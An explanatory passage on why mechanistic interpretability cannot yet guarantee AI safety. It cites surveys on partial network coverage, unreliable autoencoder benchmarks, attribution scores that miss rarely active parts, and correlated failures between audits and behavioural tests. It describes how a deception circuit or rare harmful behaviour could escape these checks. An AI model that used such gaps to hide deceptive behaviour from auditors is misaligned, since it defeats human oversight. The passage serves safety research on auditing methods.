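The 2026 surveys don't treat existing explanations as guarantees of safety. According to Barez and colleagues, the assumption that understanding a network makes it safer remains largely untested, and they recommend using mechanistic methods as one safeguard among several. They give the example of a team that examines 30 per cent of a network's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, when such a circuit could be in the other 70 per cent.

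A search through a transcoder or autoencoder has a further weakness, since finding nothing there shows only that the substitute lacks the mechanism.

The scores that a guarantee would have to rest on may also be unreliable. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which David Chanin tested benchmarks for autoencoders using artificial data with known features. Chanin built a dictionary that contained a quarter of the true features and gave their strengths exactly. On one standard score, it ranked below 11 of 35 ordinary trained dictionaries. A regulator who set a minimum value for that score could reject the better account and approve a worse one.

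Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state how much of the network it covers. For example, researchers should say they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, not that no such circuit exists. This is a clear improvement, but the percentage can mislead. Attribution scores measure how much each part influences the network's output on the inputs that the researchers ran. A part that acts on ten inputs in a million will have almost no influence on an ordinary sample, so the top 10 per cent could include nearly every part that matters on average but miss all the parts that matter for the harmful behaviour.

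They also advise combining mechanistic analysis with behavioural tests, adversarial testing and, where possible, formal verification. How much this helps depends on whether the methods miss the same cases. If two checks each miss one harmful case in ten and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But if researchers build the mechanistic account from the same kinds of input as the behavioural tests use, both checks will tend to miss the same rare cases and together may still miss nearly one in ten.
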